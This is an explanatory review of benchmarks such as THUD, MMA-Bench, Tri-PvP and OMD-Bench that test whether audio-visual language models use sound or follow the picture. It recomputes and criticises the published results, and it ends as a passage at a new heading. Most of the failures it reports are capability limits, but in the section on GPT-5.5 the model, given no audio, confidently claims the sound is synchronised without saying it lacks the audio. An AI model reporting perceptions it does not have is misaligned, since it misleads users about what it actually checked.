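Wen and colleagues tested Gemini 3.1 Pro and five open models: MiniCPM-o 4.5, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, Qwen3-Omni, Ming-flash-omni-2.0 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5. Each cell below gives accuracy in per cent on the intact clips, then on the edited ones.

| Model | Average gap | Intact → shifted | Intact → muted | Intact → swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.8 | 54.9 → 46.5 | 100.0 → 13.4 | 93.6 → 18.3 |
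| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 80.7 | 83.8 → 13.7 | 100.0 → 19.0 | 95.8 → 4.9 |
| Nemotron 3 | 46.6 | 35.9 → 26.8 | 66.2 → 4.2 | 88.7 → 19.9 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 77.3 | 100.0 → 1.4 | 95.1 → 0.0 | 75.4 → 37.3 |
| Ming-Omni 2.0 | 49.8 | 54.2 → 20.1 | 95.7 → 54.9 | 90.1 → 15.5 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 78.4 | 73.9 → 9.9 | 99.3 → 2.1 | 89.4 → 15.3 |

The average gap is the mean of the three falls. For Gemini,

$$\frac{(54.9 - 46.5) + (100.0 - 13.4) + (93.6 - 18.3)}{3} = \frac{8.4 + 86.6 + 75.3}{3} = 56.8.$$

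Nearly all of Gemini's drop in accuracy comes from muting and swapping. Its accuracy falls little on Shift because it called only 54.9% of the intact clips synchronised, so it had little accuracy to lose. Nemotron has the smallest average gap of the six for the same reason, and a model that got everything wrong would have a gap of zero. Ming-Omni and Gemini are both more accurate than Nemotron on edited clips overall, but their gaps are larger because they lead by more on intact clips.

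The gap is therefore a poor way to rank models, and the average accuracy over the versions of each clip is more informative. The table below gives these averages, based on the published figures and rounded to whole numbers. A model that always gives the same answer scores 33% on Shift, which has three versions of each clip (intact, late and early), and 50% on Mute and Swap, which have two each.

| Model | Shift (one fixed answer: 33) | Mute (one fixed answer: 50) | Swap (one fixed answer: 50) |
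|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49 | 57 | 56 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 37 | 60 | 50 |
| Nemotron 3 | 30 | 35 | 54 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 34 | 48 | 56 |
| Ming-Omni 2.0 | 31 | 75 | 53 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 31 | 51 | 52 |

By this measure, only Gemini is clearly better at judging timing than a model that always gives the same answer. Only Ming-Omni is much better at noticing silence, and no model is much better at noticing a swap. Qwen3-Omni has the highest score on swapped clips, 37.3%, but it also failed to accept the natural soundtrack on about a quarter of the intact clips, so part of its score comes from a tendency to report mismatches.

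The test is small. Nearly every percentage in Wen and colleagues' table corresponds to a whole number of clips out of 142, or out of 284 for the shifted copies. With 142 clips, a score near 18% has a sampling error of about six points either way, so the Swap scores of Gemini, Nemotron, Ming-Omni and MiMo are too close to rank. The falls of 75 points or more are far larger than that error.

### The habit of answering "synchronised"

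Qwen3-Omni's 100% on intact clips looks like perfect timing until it is set beside the 1.4% on shifted ones. It called 98% of the shifted clips synchronised. Wen and colleagues give it a combined synchronisation score of 34.3%, which is just the average over the three versions:

$$\frac{100 + 1.4 + 1.4}{3} = 34.3.$$

A program that printed "synchronised" without opening the file would score 33.3%.

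A second set of clips, VGGSoundSync, gave similar results. Wen and colleagues shifted the soundtracks by various amounts, and Qwen3-Omni and MiniCPM-o failed at every size of offset, including large ones that should be easy to notice. Gemini did better as the offset grew, as we would expect from a model that compares sound and picture with limited precision.

Gemini's results on the accident clips also suggest a weak ability to detect offsets. Between 19% and 22% of its answers on shifted clips detected an offset but gave the wrong direction. Together with the 46.5% that were fully right, this means it detected an offset in roughly two-thirds of the shifted clips, compared with false alarms on 45% of the intact ones. Wen and colleagues say that models which flag an offset get its direction wrong about half the time. That fits Ming-Omni, but Gemini seems to have been right about seven times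 in ten. Its false alarms are odd because a Gemini model had drafted the event times, and clips could enter the test automatically only if that draft placed the sound within half a second of the human check. Finding each event separately may be easier than comparing them, or the draft may have come from a different version of Gemini.

Zhang, Mahendra and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *AVTrace*, using a yes-or-no question about synchronisation. Their test has 444 synchronised clips and 556 that they desynchronised by shifting the whole soundtrack, shifting one event, replacing part of the audio or splicing clips together. Always answering "no" would score 55.6%, and all five open models scored less, from 41.4% to 49.7%. Qwen3-Omni scored 43.5%, close to the 44.4% that always answering "yes" would give. Since 2.4% of its answers were unusable and counted as wrong, its score is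 consistent with answering "yes" almost every time, although other mixtures of answers could produce the same total.

Two of the five models, Gemma 4 E4B and InteractiveOmni, received only the first 30 seconds of each clip. Half the clips in the pool were 50 seconds or longer, so some of the faults may have occurred after the part these models received. Sparse frame sampling is a less likely explanation for their errors. When Zhang and colleagues raised Gemma's sampling rate from one frame every eight seconds to two frames per second, its accuracy on a separate development set rose only from 43.8% to 44.2%.

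### How the Mute and Swap answers were scored

The Shift prompt asks directly whether the tracks are synchronised and, if not, in which direction and by how much they are offset. The Mute prompt, "Describe the audio you hear in this video", and the Swap prompt, "Describe what you see in the video and what you hear in the audio", don't mention a possible edit. GPT-5.4 then labels each description, acting as an LLM judge (a language model that grades another model's free text).

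The Mute prompt implies that the clip has sound, which may encourage a model to describe sound that isn't there. The right answer is still unambiguous, and Ming-Omni gave it on more than half of the muted clips, while Qwen3-Omni never did.

The Swap scores are harder to interpret. The judge is told to label an answer "mismatched" only if it says the sound doesn't fit the picture, or expresses confusion or doubt about it. Ambiguous answers count as "synced". The judge sees the model's answer but no description of the replacement soundtrack. A model might describe the siren scene as "a woman walks her dog past a blue car, and a siren is wailing". That description is correct but doesn't mention a mismatch, so the judge could well mark it wrong. Gemini's 18.3% is therefore the share of swapped clips on which it volunteered that something was off. It could have heard the new soundtrack correctly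 on a larger share, but checking this would require comparing its answers with the actual sounds.

The choice of replacement soundtracks also makes the test harder. In one of Wen and colleagues' examples, a compilation of accidents with bats and balls has the soundtrack of another accident compilation. Shouts, laughter and thuds would suit either video. The results don't include human scores, so we don't know how many of these swaps a person would catch.

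The paper also contradicts itself on muted clips. Wen and colleagues write that every model invents sound on more than 63% of them, but Ming-Omni scored 54.9% on Mute, so it can have invented sound in at most 45.1% of its answers. The prompt doesn't explain this, because both appendices that describe the scoring give the same one. However, they list different labels for the judge. One lists synchronised, delayed, early and muted, with unclear answers counted as synchronised. The other lists muted, audio described and visual only.

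That difference should push the figures the other way, though. With three labels, an answer that describes only the picture has its own category and no longer counts as an error about sound, so the rate of invented sound should fall. To reach 63%, about 18 in every 100 of Ming-Omni's answers would have to count as "muted" under one scheme and as a description of audio under the other. An answer such as "no speech or music, only a faint hum" might be classified both ways, but 18 in 100 is a lot of such answers.

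A likelier explanation is that the sentence wrongly extends a true statement about Swap to Mute. The lowest error rate on swapped clips is Qwen3-Omni's 62.7%, which rounds to the 63% in question. Elsewhere Wen and colleagues write that five of the six models invent matching audio on over 80% of muted clips, which agrees with their table. The exception is Ming-Omni, at about 45%. It seems safest to use these figures for Mute.

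### Why GPT-5.5 has no scores

Wen and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5 on the questions, but gave it only the video frames. Any correct answer about sound would have been a guess, and listing its scores in the table would have made them look like a measure of audio understanding.

GPT-5.5 did not receive the audio, so its answers came entirely from the picture and the question. It said of a clip whose sound arrived 2.39 seconds late that the tracks appeared to be synchronised, that the impact sound lined up with the visible fall, and that any offset was probably under 0.1 to 0.2 seconds. Asked whether a swapped soundtrack matched its clip, it answered "yes". The "synchronised" verdicts of models that did receive the audio look much the same.

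These results don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that the problem appears in OpenAI's models as well as Google's, at least if the problem is relying on the picture instead of the available sound. GPT-5.5 had no sound to use, and its mistake was not saying so.

THUD would have stronger evidence about why models invent sounds if it had also paired the silent soundtrack with a blank screen. A model that still described a thud would be responding to the prompt, and one that reported silence only when the screen was blank would be responding to the picture. Wen and colleagues give examples of models writing nearly identical captions for the same visible event with different soundtracks. This is good evidence that the captions aren't based on the sound, and the picture is the obvious alternative source when the invented sounds fit the scene.

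### One instrument missing from an ensemble

An earlier and smaller test, from *When Eyes and Ears Disagree* (Ye, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), uses 39 videos of several instruments playing together, with one instrument muted throughout each video. It asks 73 questions of the form "Is there a cello sound?" about the muted instruments. This is the first half of the paper's benchmark, AV-ConfuseBench. The second half replaces the soundtracks of 20 videos with each of five sounds (wind, birdsong, rain, an electric drill and thunder), making 100 items, and asks models to describe what they see and hear. A language model scores the visual and audio parts of each description from 0 to 5.

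| Model (2025 test) | Muted instrument: correct "no" (%) | Replaced sound: audio score | Replaced sound: picture score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video-LLaMA2 (7B) | 2.7 | 0.88 | 3.88 |
| Baichuan-Omni (7B) | 5.5 | 1.12 | 4.07 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni (7B) | 9.6 | 1.02 | 4.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.8 | 2.24 | 4.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.5 | 2.83 | 4.66 |

Every correct answer in the muting half of the test is "no", so a model that always says "no" would score 100% and one that always says "yes" would score 0%, regardless of the audio. Ye and colleagues ask nothing about the instruments that are still playing, and they give no results for the same videos before muting. Without these comparisons, the test can't separate visual dominance from yes-bias.

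The prompt also hints at the answer. It begins "This is a video of audio corruption where some instrument sound is muted", and the question that follows is always about the muted instrument. A model could therefore answer correctly by inferring which instrument is muted from the question, without using the audio. Some of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 68.5% may come from this inference, which its thinking mode would make easier. The hint also makes the open models' results more striking, because they answered "yes" more than 90% of the time despite the warning that an instrument was missing. The cause could be the picture or a habit of agreeing, but their answers were clearly insensitive to both the sound and the warning.

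The test has 73 questions, so each answer changes a model's score by about 1.4 percentage points. Ye and colleagues write that 38.36% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's responses were wrong, which is 28 answers, but their table implies 31.5%, or 23 answers. The table is probably more reliable, since its two columns for each model add up to 100%. Nobody appears to have measured how well people do on these questions, and picking out a missing viola from a string group is much harder than noticing total silence.

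Replaced soundtracks are easier to notice, since a drill sounds little like a keyboard. Models described the picture far better than the sound, but without scores for the original soundtracks, we can't tell how much of the difference the replacement caused. For this half, Ye and colleagues name GPT-4 as the judge in the results caption but DeepSeek in the task description, so comparing these scores with those from another study would be unreliable.

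### Moving the sound without silencing it

A shifted or muted soundtrack can contain an unnatural stretch of silence, and a model may give a stock answer to a question about synchronisation. *SyncRA* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids both problems. It uses 100 videos with speech and four short phrases from each, one from each of four equal windows of time. The model has to pick which of four scenes is visible while a given phrase is spoken. The test exchanges windows 1 and 3, and windows 2 and 4, in the sound, the picture or both. The versions of each video work as follows for a phrase originally spoken in the first window.

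| Version of the clip | Window in which the phrase plays | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | First | Scene 1 |
| Sound exchanged | Third | Scene 3 |
| Picture exchanged | First | Scene 3 |
| Both exchanged | Third | Scene 1 |

A phrase counts as solved only if the model answers all four versions correctly. A model that always names the scene from the intact clip gets two of the four right, so it gets no credit. Random guessing has a 1 in 256 (0.4%) chance of solving a phrase. This scoring rule prevents the shortcut that let Qwen3-Omni score 100% on THUD's intact clips.

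Before any extra training, MiniCPM-o 4.5 solved 35.5% of the 400 phrases, Qwen3-Omni 13.25%, Qwen2.5-Omni (7B) 2.25% and Nemotron 0.5%. These are poor results, and Xu and colleagues report that models often answered as if the original pairing were still in place. But MiniCPM's score is far above chance, so it evidently keeps some information about which sound goes with which scene, even though it got only 13.7% of THUD's shifted clips right. Its "synchronised" answers on THUD may partly reflect a default reply to that question, or difficulty with offsets as short as two seconds. Scores on Shift are therefore weak evidence that a model cannot detect timing at all.

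Jeong, Kim and Ro (2026), in *Modality-Shift Contrastive Decoding for Temporally Grounded Audio-Visual Understanding*, ran a related test on one model, OmniVinci. Each clip shows four actions and has an unrelated cue sound added to the audio. The model must say which action is happening when the cue sounds. The researchers then moved the whole soundtrack 4, 8 or 16 seconds earlier or later and kept the cases in which the cue now coincided with a different action. OmniVinci chose the new correct action in 22.7% to 29.4% of cases and the old one in 34.3% to 38.0%.

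Jeong and colleagues interpret this as limited sensitivity to timing, which seems right but doesn't explain the preference for the original action. The cue has no natural connection with any of the actions, and after the shift nothing in the timing points to the original one. If the model were simply failing to use the sound, its errors should be spread over all the wrong options. Some feature of the clips or questions, such as the prominence of the original action, may make that action a likely choice regardless of the audio. If so, part of OmniVinci's 44.3% accuracy on the unshifted questions may not come from using the sound.

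Deleting the soundtrack tests whether the audio contributes to a task. *AVTrace* did this with Qwen3-Omni, and some of the model's scores for locating events in time fell. *What Does the Model See?* (2026), a study of models that label videos for social research, found that the effect depends heavily on the task. Without the soundtrack, every model's score for detecting hateful content fell, by 0.10 to 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. For seven categories that depend on what people say in news clips, the two Gemma 4 models' scores changed by 0.01 or less. THUD therefore doesn't show that these models discard sound, because they can use it when it adds information to a task and still describe a thud that isn't there.

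### Newer models

No known study has repeated THUD's three edits on a model released after May 2026. The later studies of timing by Xu, Zhang and Jeong and their colleagues used open models, several of which Wen and colleagues had already tested. The closest thing to such a test on a newer model is *MOZAIC* (2026), a deepfake benchmark in which models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, must identify which parts of a clip are fake.

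*MOZAIC* also tested five of its models with one stream missing. Removing the audio changed their overall accuracy by at most 3.5 points, and three of the five improved. With both streams, Gemini 3.8 Flash reached a balanced accuracy of 64.0% at judging whether the video was fake, and it was the only one of the five to make clear use of the picture. None of them could reliably detect manipulated audio while the video was present. This is consistent with models relying little on sound when they also have a picture, but detecting synthetic audio is a specialised skill, and Qwen3-Omni scored only 58.6% at it with the picture removed. These results don't show whether Gemini 3.8 Flash would report a thud on a muted clip.

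In May 2026, Wen and colleagues' project page still listed THUD's evaluation data as "coming soon", so anyone wanting to run the test at that point would have had to rebuild it.

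## Which stream the answer follows when sound and picture disagree

An answer that doesn't mention a swap could have come from either stream. A tester can learn more by pairing a picture of one clear subject with the sound of another and checking which subject the answer matches. If the question names a stream, an answer that matches the other one is an error. Otherwise, the test measures which stream the model prefers.

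### One clip, two questions

In *Some Modalities are More Equal Than Others*, Chen, Chakka and colleagues (2025) ask models two multiple-choice questions about each clip in their benchmark, MMA-Bench. One is which class best describes the visual content, and the other is which class best describes the sound. The model receives both streams each time, so only the wording of the question indicates which one to use. For a video of a church bell with a barking dog on the soundtrack, the right answer is the bell for the visual question and the dog for the sound question.

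The clips come from the evaluation part of AudioSet, a collection of YouTube clips that typically last ten seconds. Chen and colleagues narrowed 20,371 clips down in four steps:

1. They reduced AudioSet's 527 sound classes to 61 by merging fine distinctions and dropping sounds with no visible source (an alarm) or an ambiguous one (a hiss).
2. Qwen2.5-Omni answered yes-or-no questions about whether the object was visible and the sound audible, with one stream removed and with both present. A clip survived only if all four answers were "yes".
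3. Two researchers checked the remaining clips and kept those that both approved, which left 658 clips in 49 classes.
4. They gave a copy of each clip a randomly chosen soundtrack from a different class. This produced 658 mismatched clips and a total of 1,316.

These labels are more reliable than AVHBench's because people confirmed that each original clip has one dominant sound with a visible source. The filter may slightly favour Qwen2.5-Omni, since that model had already answered "yes" four times on each clip in its test.

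The table gives accuracy in per cent on matched clips, then on mismatched ones, in the tests of November 2025.

| Model | Question about the picture | Question about the sound |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.9 → 95.3 | 60.4 → 25.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 96.7 → 91.9 | 57.2 → 9.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 94.9 → 94.1 | 59.2 → 4.0 |
| Qwen3-Omni (30B) | 92.9 → 83.7 | 57.4 → 14.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni (7B) | 76.7 → 58.7 | 46.6 → 25.2 |
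| VideoLLaMA2 | 56.4 → 36.1 | 36.1 → 18.5 |
| ChatBridge | 51.6 → 54.7 | 41.6 → 7.1 |
| PandaGPT | 28.8 → 29.8 | 13.1 → 1.2 |

Qwen2.5-Omni and VideoLLaMA2 lost between 18 and 21 points both on questions about the picture when the soundtrack was wrong and on questions about the sound when the picture was wrong. Chen and colleagues conclude that these models combine the streams but can't suppress the misleading one.

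Accuracy on the picture changed by no more than about a point for Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and PandaGPT, while their accuracy on the sound fell to 4.0% and 1.2%. Random guessing among the 49 classes would score about 2%. Chen and colleagues describe this pattern as "seeing without listening". PandaGPT is a poor example of it, because it identified the picture in fewer than a third of the clips and its accuracy on sound was already low. Flash-Lite is much better evidence, because its accuracy on sound fell by 55 points.

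### Lost help and active interference

Swapping the picture can lower accuracy on the sound question in two ways. The model may lose the help that the matching picture gave it in identifying the sound, and the wrong picture may pull the answer towards the wrong class. To separate these effects, Chen and colleagues ran a condition that kept the original sound but turned every frame black.

| Model, question about the sound | Matching picture | Black screen | Wrong picture |
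|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni (7B) | 46.6 | 33.7 | 25.2 |
| Qwen3-Omni (30B) | 57.4 | 44.7 | 14.6 |

Both models lost about 13 points when the picture went black. The wrong picture lowered Qwen2.5-Omni's score by another 9 points and Qwen3-Omni's by another 30, even though Qwen3-Omni, the larger and newer model, was better at identifying sounds without a picture.

In an appendix, Chen and colleagues suspect that the cause is a weak audio signal, not a preference for the picture. The black-screen scores partly support this, since neither model identified even half of the sounds. But the wrong picture lowered scores considerably more than no picture did, which should not happen if weak audio were the whole explanation. Fine-tuning on mismatched clips also raised Qwen2.5-Omni's score with the wrong picture from 25.2% to 79.8%, which suggests that the model was already receiving usable information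 about the sound before fine-tuning.

When Chen and colleagues replaced the soundtrack with silence and asked about the sound, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the visible object's class for 95.6% of clips, compared with only 60.4% with the real, matching soundtrack. They take the result with silence as evidence that the picture drives the decision. The gap between the scores also counts against the idea that the model ignores sound, because a model that always answered from the picture would have scored about 95% with the real soundtrack too. The soundtrack evidently changed about a third of Gemini's answers, mostly for the worse. The published scores don't include the wrong classes it chose, so we can't tell whether it confused similar sounds or picked up something in the background.

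Asking Qwen2.5-Omni to reason step by step didn't resolve the conflict. On mismatched clips, its accuracy on the sound rose from 25.2% to 31.2%, but its accuracy on the picture fell from 58.7% to 53.3%.

### Adding "None of the above"

The silent clips had no right answer because every option was a kind of sound. Chen and colleagues therefore added "None of the above" and repeated two of the conditions, one with questions about the picture when the screen is black and one with questions about the sound when the soundtrack is silent. The new option is correct in both.

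| Model | Black screen: chose "None of the above" (%) | Silence: chose "None of the above" (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.0 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-Omni (30B) | 15.1 | 11.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni (7B) | 10.9 | 9.9 |
| ChatBridge | 55.8 | 37.7 |
| PandaGPT | 11.3 | 0.6 |

A Gemini Pro model chose it for 47.4% of the black-screen clips but only 3.8% of the silent ones. The paper labels this model 1.5 Pro here, but the rest of the row matches 2.5 Pro's scores in the main results, so the version is uncertain.

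The results on silent clips match those on THUD's muted clips, where most models also described sounds that weren't there. The black-screen results show the opposite error, audio-driven video hallucination, since many models chose a visual class when there was nothing to see. ChatBridge has the highest scores in both columns, although it is one of the weaker models on ordinary clips. A model that chooses "None of the above" too readily would also score well here, so to interpret ChatBridge's scores we would need to know how often it chooses that option when both streams are intact.

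### Three inputs, three different answers

Text can also override the other streams. When Chen and colleagues put a false caption such as "Video_caption: Vehicle." before the question, Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy on questions about the picture fell from 76.7% to 37.8%, a bigger drop than the wrong soundtrack caused. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost only 1.9 points. Other researchers have therefore tested text as a third conflicting stream, using questions that favour none of the three.

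Yan and colleagues did this in April 2026 with the three-way conflicts described earlier, which use still images. Their 1,000 items cover six categories, such as animals, vehicles and musical instruments, and are drawn equally from all 20 possible sets of three categories. They shuffled the options so that a habit of answering "A" would not favour any input.

Eight of the ten models chose the option that matched the image more than half the time. Gemini 3 Flash did so on 82% of items, and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the image on 72% and the text on 7%. The other two models, Qwen3-Omni and Ming-Lite-Omni 1.5, each chose the text on 52%. Every model chose the sound on less than 21% of items. Most chose it on 10% or fewer, and Ming-Lite-Omni 1.5 chose it on 1%.

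Yan and colleagues also tested the inputs in pairs. All ten models chose the image more often than either the text or the sound, and the text more often than the sound. But Qwen3-Omni and Ming-Lite-Omni preferred text when all three inputs were present. For Ming-Lite-Omni, adding a sound it almost never chose seems to have reversed its ranking of text and image. Its lead for text was only about five points, so sampling error may explain part of the reversal. Even so, the reversal is a reason not to treat these rates as a fixed order of trust, and it fits the earlier finding that preference between text and images depends on the set-up.

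The text also had an advantage in this test, because the statement "the bird is squawking" is almost identical to the option "bird squawking" and a model could match the words without recognizing anything. Most models' answers still followed the image.

### Photographs and sentences, recordings and voices

In *Tri-PvP*, Piao, Chen and colleagues (2026) object that tests like this confuse the input channel with the kind of evidence it contains. A photograph of a dog is direct evidence, while the sentence "this is a dog" is a claim. A model that follows the image may favour either images or direct evidence, which images usually supply.

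The September 2026 benchmark by Piao and colleagues varies the form of the image and the form of the audio separately. The image is either a photograph or a sentence such as "A cat is involved here" printed on a white background. The audio is either a recording or a synthetic voice speaking such a sentence. The text is always a sentence. The benchmark has 500 sets of three conflicting labels in each of four domains (animals, emotions, environment and music). Each set appears in all four combinations of image and audio form, which gives 8,000 items.

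The questions are open-ended and avoid words like "see" and "hear". An LLM judge, GPT-5.4 nano, sorted each answer into one of eight categories by which input or inputs it matched. The researchers checked 800 of its decisions and agreed with 97.1% of them.

The tests covered five models, Qwen2.5-Omni, MiniCPM-o 4.5, Qwen3-Omni in its thinking version, Gemma 4 E4B and Gemini 3 Flash, with four versions, for a total of 20 combinations. Answers that followed only the image were the largest category in 18 of the 20 combinations. Among answers that followed a single input, those that followed the audio were the rarest, also in 18 combinations.

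Words had less influence than non-verbal evidence in images, but more in audio. When the audio was a spoken sentence, Qwen2.5-Omni followed the image on 49.7% of items if it was a photograph and 12.7% if it was a printed sentence. When the image was a photograph, Gemma followed the audio on 25.4% of items if it was speech and 0.9% if it was a non-speech recording. Piao and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that this reflects how developers train the encoders. Vision encoders generally learn to represent the contents of pictures, while many audio encoders start from speech recognition. If this is right, these models would be least likely to follow non-speech sounds such as sirens.

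Piao and colleagues also tried all six orders of the inputs with Qwen2.5-Omni and Gemma. The order had large effects when all three inputs contained sentences. Qwen2.5-Omni followed the printed sentence on 12.2% of items when the image came first and 44.0% when it came last, just before the question. Gemma followed it on 75.9% when the image came first and 17.4% when it came second. With a photograph and a recording, however, Qwen2.5-Omni followed the audio on at most 4.1% of items and Gemma on at most 0.9%, whatever the audio's position. The order of the inputs therefore can't explain why these models rarely follow recorded sounds.

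### Do the answers mention the disagreement?

Piao and colleagues count an answer as neutral if it acknowledges the conflict without dismissing an input, lists what all three inputs contain without choosing one, or declines to answer. They consider a neutral answer the appropriate response because nothing in the test makes one input more reliable than another.

Neutral answers were most common when all three inputs contained sentences. The last column of the table is the product of the two before it, and estimates how many of all answers were neutral and stated the conflict openly.

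| Model, sentences in all three inputs | Neutral answers (%) | Share of these that state the conflict (%) | Share of all answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 60.1 | 75.7 | 45.5 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 13.6 | 48.3 | 6.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.6 | 61.5 | 7.1 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 7.2 | 21.7 | 1.6 |
| Qwen3-Omni Thinking | 1.5 | 20.0 | 0.3 |

When the inputs were a photograph and a recording, a pairing closer to an ordinary clip, Qwen2.5-Omni gave neutral answers 8.6% of the time and Gemma 0.7%, averaged over all six orders.

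These figures are a low estimate of how often models detect a conflict. If an answer notes the disagreement and then confidently picks a side, the judge counts it as following that side. Piao and colleagues also removed the thinking models' reasoning text before judging, so the judge would have missed any conflicts Qwen3-Omni noted there. A model's hidden states may also reflect conflicts that its answer doesn't mention. In *Senses Wide Shut*, Nguyen, Gao and colleagues (2026) found that hidden states encode a mismatch between a false claim and the input even when the model almost never rejects the claim.

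### Abstaining and lowering confidence

*Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez, March 2026) tests abstention by offering it as an answer option. Each item in the benchmark, OMD-Bench, starts with a video, a sound and a written passage about the same thing, such as a dog or a guitar. To answer the question, the model must recognise that thing and know a fact about it, such as how many strings a guitar has. The researchers then replace some of the inputs with material about other things, chosen at random.

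Three inputs that can each be original or replaced give $2^3 = 8$ versions of a question. There are 255 questions, and each exists with real footage and with AI-generated footage, so the total is

$$255 \times 8 \times 2 = 4{,}080.$$

The stated total of 4,080 is therefore correct. The paper's limitations section calculates it as 27 things times about 9.4 questions each times 8 versions, but that product is only about 2,030 because it omits the doubling for the two kinds of footage. The 4,080 items give less evidence than 4,080 independent questions would, since each question appears 16 times.

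The table shows results for three of the ten models on generated footage, without step-by-step prompting. Confidence is the probability the model gave to the option it chose.

| | No input replaced | One | Two | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention correct, by human labels (%) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 97.6 |
| Gemini 2.5: abstained | 1.2 | 5.5 | 20.0 | 59.6 |
| Gemini 2.5: accuracy | 96.5 | 91.0 | 70.5 | 60.0 |
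| Gemini 2.5: confidence | 99.7 | 99.3 | 98.5 | 96.9 |
| Qwen3-Omni Instruct: abstained | 3.9 | 10.5 | 28.5 | 63.9 |
| Qwen3-Omni Instruct: accuracy | 91.0 | 83.9 | 63.8 | 65.1 |
| Qwen3-Omni Instruct: confidence | 94.9 | 91.2 | 86.8 | 80.5 |
| VideoLLaMA2: abstained | 0.4 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 14.9 |
| VideoLLaMA2: accuracy | 91.0 | 83.8 | 68.2 | 16.1 |
| VideoLLaMA2: confidence | 93.2 | 89.9 | 83.1 | 72.8 |

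All ten models abstained more often as more inputs changed, so their answers responded to the conflict. When all three inputs were wrong, the models abstained 14.9% to 81.4% of the time, whereas people would have abstained almost every time.

A model's confidence should roughly match its accuracy. It should not necessarily fall as the conflict grows, because a model can be rightly confident that it ought to abstain. In these tests, confidence didn't match accuracy. With all three inputs replaced, Gemini 2.5 was 97% confident and 60% accurate, and VideoLLaMA2 was 73% confident and 16% accurate. Al Nazi and colleagues computed confidence differently for Gemini than for the two open models, so Gemini's confidence levels aren't comparable with theirs. With step-by-step prompting, six of the eight models whose confidence could be measured were at or near 100% confident however many inputs were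 wrong.

The results with two replaced inputs are harder to interpret. The replacements are independent, so the three inputs normally show three different things, as in *Tri-PvP*. Annotators were instructed to choose abstention when the inputs point to different things and the evidence conflicts, yet abstaining is right for only 1.2% of these items by the final labels. The most likely reason is that the options always include the answer for the original thing but rarely the answers for the replacements, which leaves only one option with any support. A model that declined to answer because the inputs contradicted each other would be marked wrong here and right by Piao and colleagues.

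This affects the ranking. Al Nazi and colleagues score abstention by the average gap between a model's abstention rate $A_k$ and the human rate $A^*_k$ when $k$ inputs are replaced:

$$\text{ACE} = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=0}^{3} \left|A_k - A^*_k\right|.$$

Gemini 2.5 has the best (lowest) score on generated footage, 15.8. Gemini 2.0 is fifth with 21.1 because it abstained on 43.8% of the items with two replaced inputs. Without those items, Gemini 2.0 comes first with 14.0, and Gemini 2.5 scores 14.9. A model that never abstained would score 24.7 on the original measure, and two of the ten models, Phi-4 and VITA-1.5, did only slightly better, with 23.8 each.

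### What a preference proves

Following the picture can be the sensible choice when the question doesn't name a stream. Suppose that a clip has a single subject, that a model identifies it correctly from the picture with probability $p_v$ and from the sound with probability $p_a$, and that its errors are independent. If the two readings disagree, the odds that the picture's reading is the right one are

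$$\frac{p_v\,(1 - p_a)}{p_a\,(1 - p_v)}.$$

On MMA-Bench's matched clips, Qwen2.5-Omni identified 71.5% of the subjects from the picture with the sound removed and 33.7% of the sounds with a black screen. These rates give odds of about 4.9 to 1 in favor of the picture. A model that had learned from ordinary video, where the streams mostly agree, would do better to follow the picture in most conflicts.

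The assumption of a single subject fails for a swapped clip, because the bell is visible and the dog is audible. The best reply to "what is happening?" would mention both, but a multiple-choice test that allows only one can't record that reply. A high selection rate for the image therefore shows which stream a model favors when it has to choose one.

When the question asks specifically about the sound, the odds no longer justify an answer taken from the picture, so answering "church bell" because the picture shows one is an error if a dog is clearly barking. The picture can still help to interpret an unclear sound, such as a hiss that might be steam or a snake. *CAD* (2026), a paper on decoding methods, notes that audio-visual reasoning needs complementary evidence from both streams, although inconsistent streams may interfere with each other. The 13 points that the Qwen models gained from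 a matching picture are an example of useful influence.

Some answers may follow neither stream. *Compositional Failure in Audio-Visual LLMs* (Sudheer, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested VideoLLaMA2 in three training configurations on yes-or-no items from AVHBench. Accuracy stayed near chance in all three, although the model's lean towards "yes" or "no" changed substantially between them. The paper calls this prior dominance, meaning that the model keeps to a preferred answer pattern that depends only weakly on the inputs. A tester who saw only the "yes" answers might mistake that pattern for trust in the picture.

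### How far the still-image results apply to video

Yan, Piao and their colleagues used still images, so their percentages may not hold for video. A photograph rarely shows whether a dog is barking, while a video can show its mouth closed throughout. A video also normally implies that one camera captured its sound and picture, while a separate photograph and recording do not. For a video, Qwen2.5-Omni alternates short blocks of picture and sound tokens, but it receives a separate image and recording one after the other. Piao and colleagues found that the order of separate inputs can change its answers.

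Models were also weaker on sound than on video in these two benchmarks. On MMA-Bench's videos, all eight models except VideoLLaMA2 lost more accuracy on the question about the sound than on the one about the picture. On OMD-Bench, when only one of the three inputs was still the original, the ten models averaged 68.7% if it was the video and 36.4% if it was the sound.

The preference for pictures over text is less well established. When only one input was original, OMD-Bench's average was highest, at 79.6%, if that input was the text. Replacing only the text lowered accuracy from 90.0% to 70.5%, while replacing only the video lowered it to 83.9% and only the sound to 89.3%. Al Nazi and colleagues caution that their written passages may be richer than the other inputs, whereas Yan and Piao and their colleagues used single sentences. The studies also tested different models. The newest Gemini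 models in these two video tests are version 2.5, but Yan and colleagues found the strongest preferences for the picture in Gemini 3 models.

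## What models write when asked to describe the sound

A model asked to describe a soundtrack in its own words can mention any sound, so its answer can contain errors that no prepared question covers. Scoring these descriptions is harder, because a person or another model has to check each sentence against the recording or a written account of it.

### A thousand sentences from Video-LLaMA

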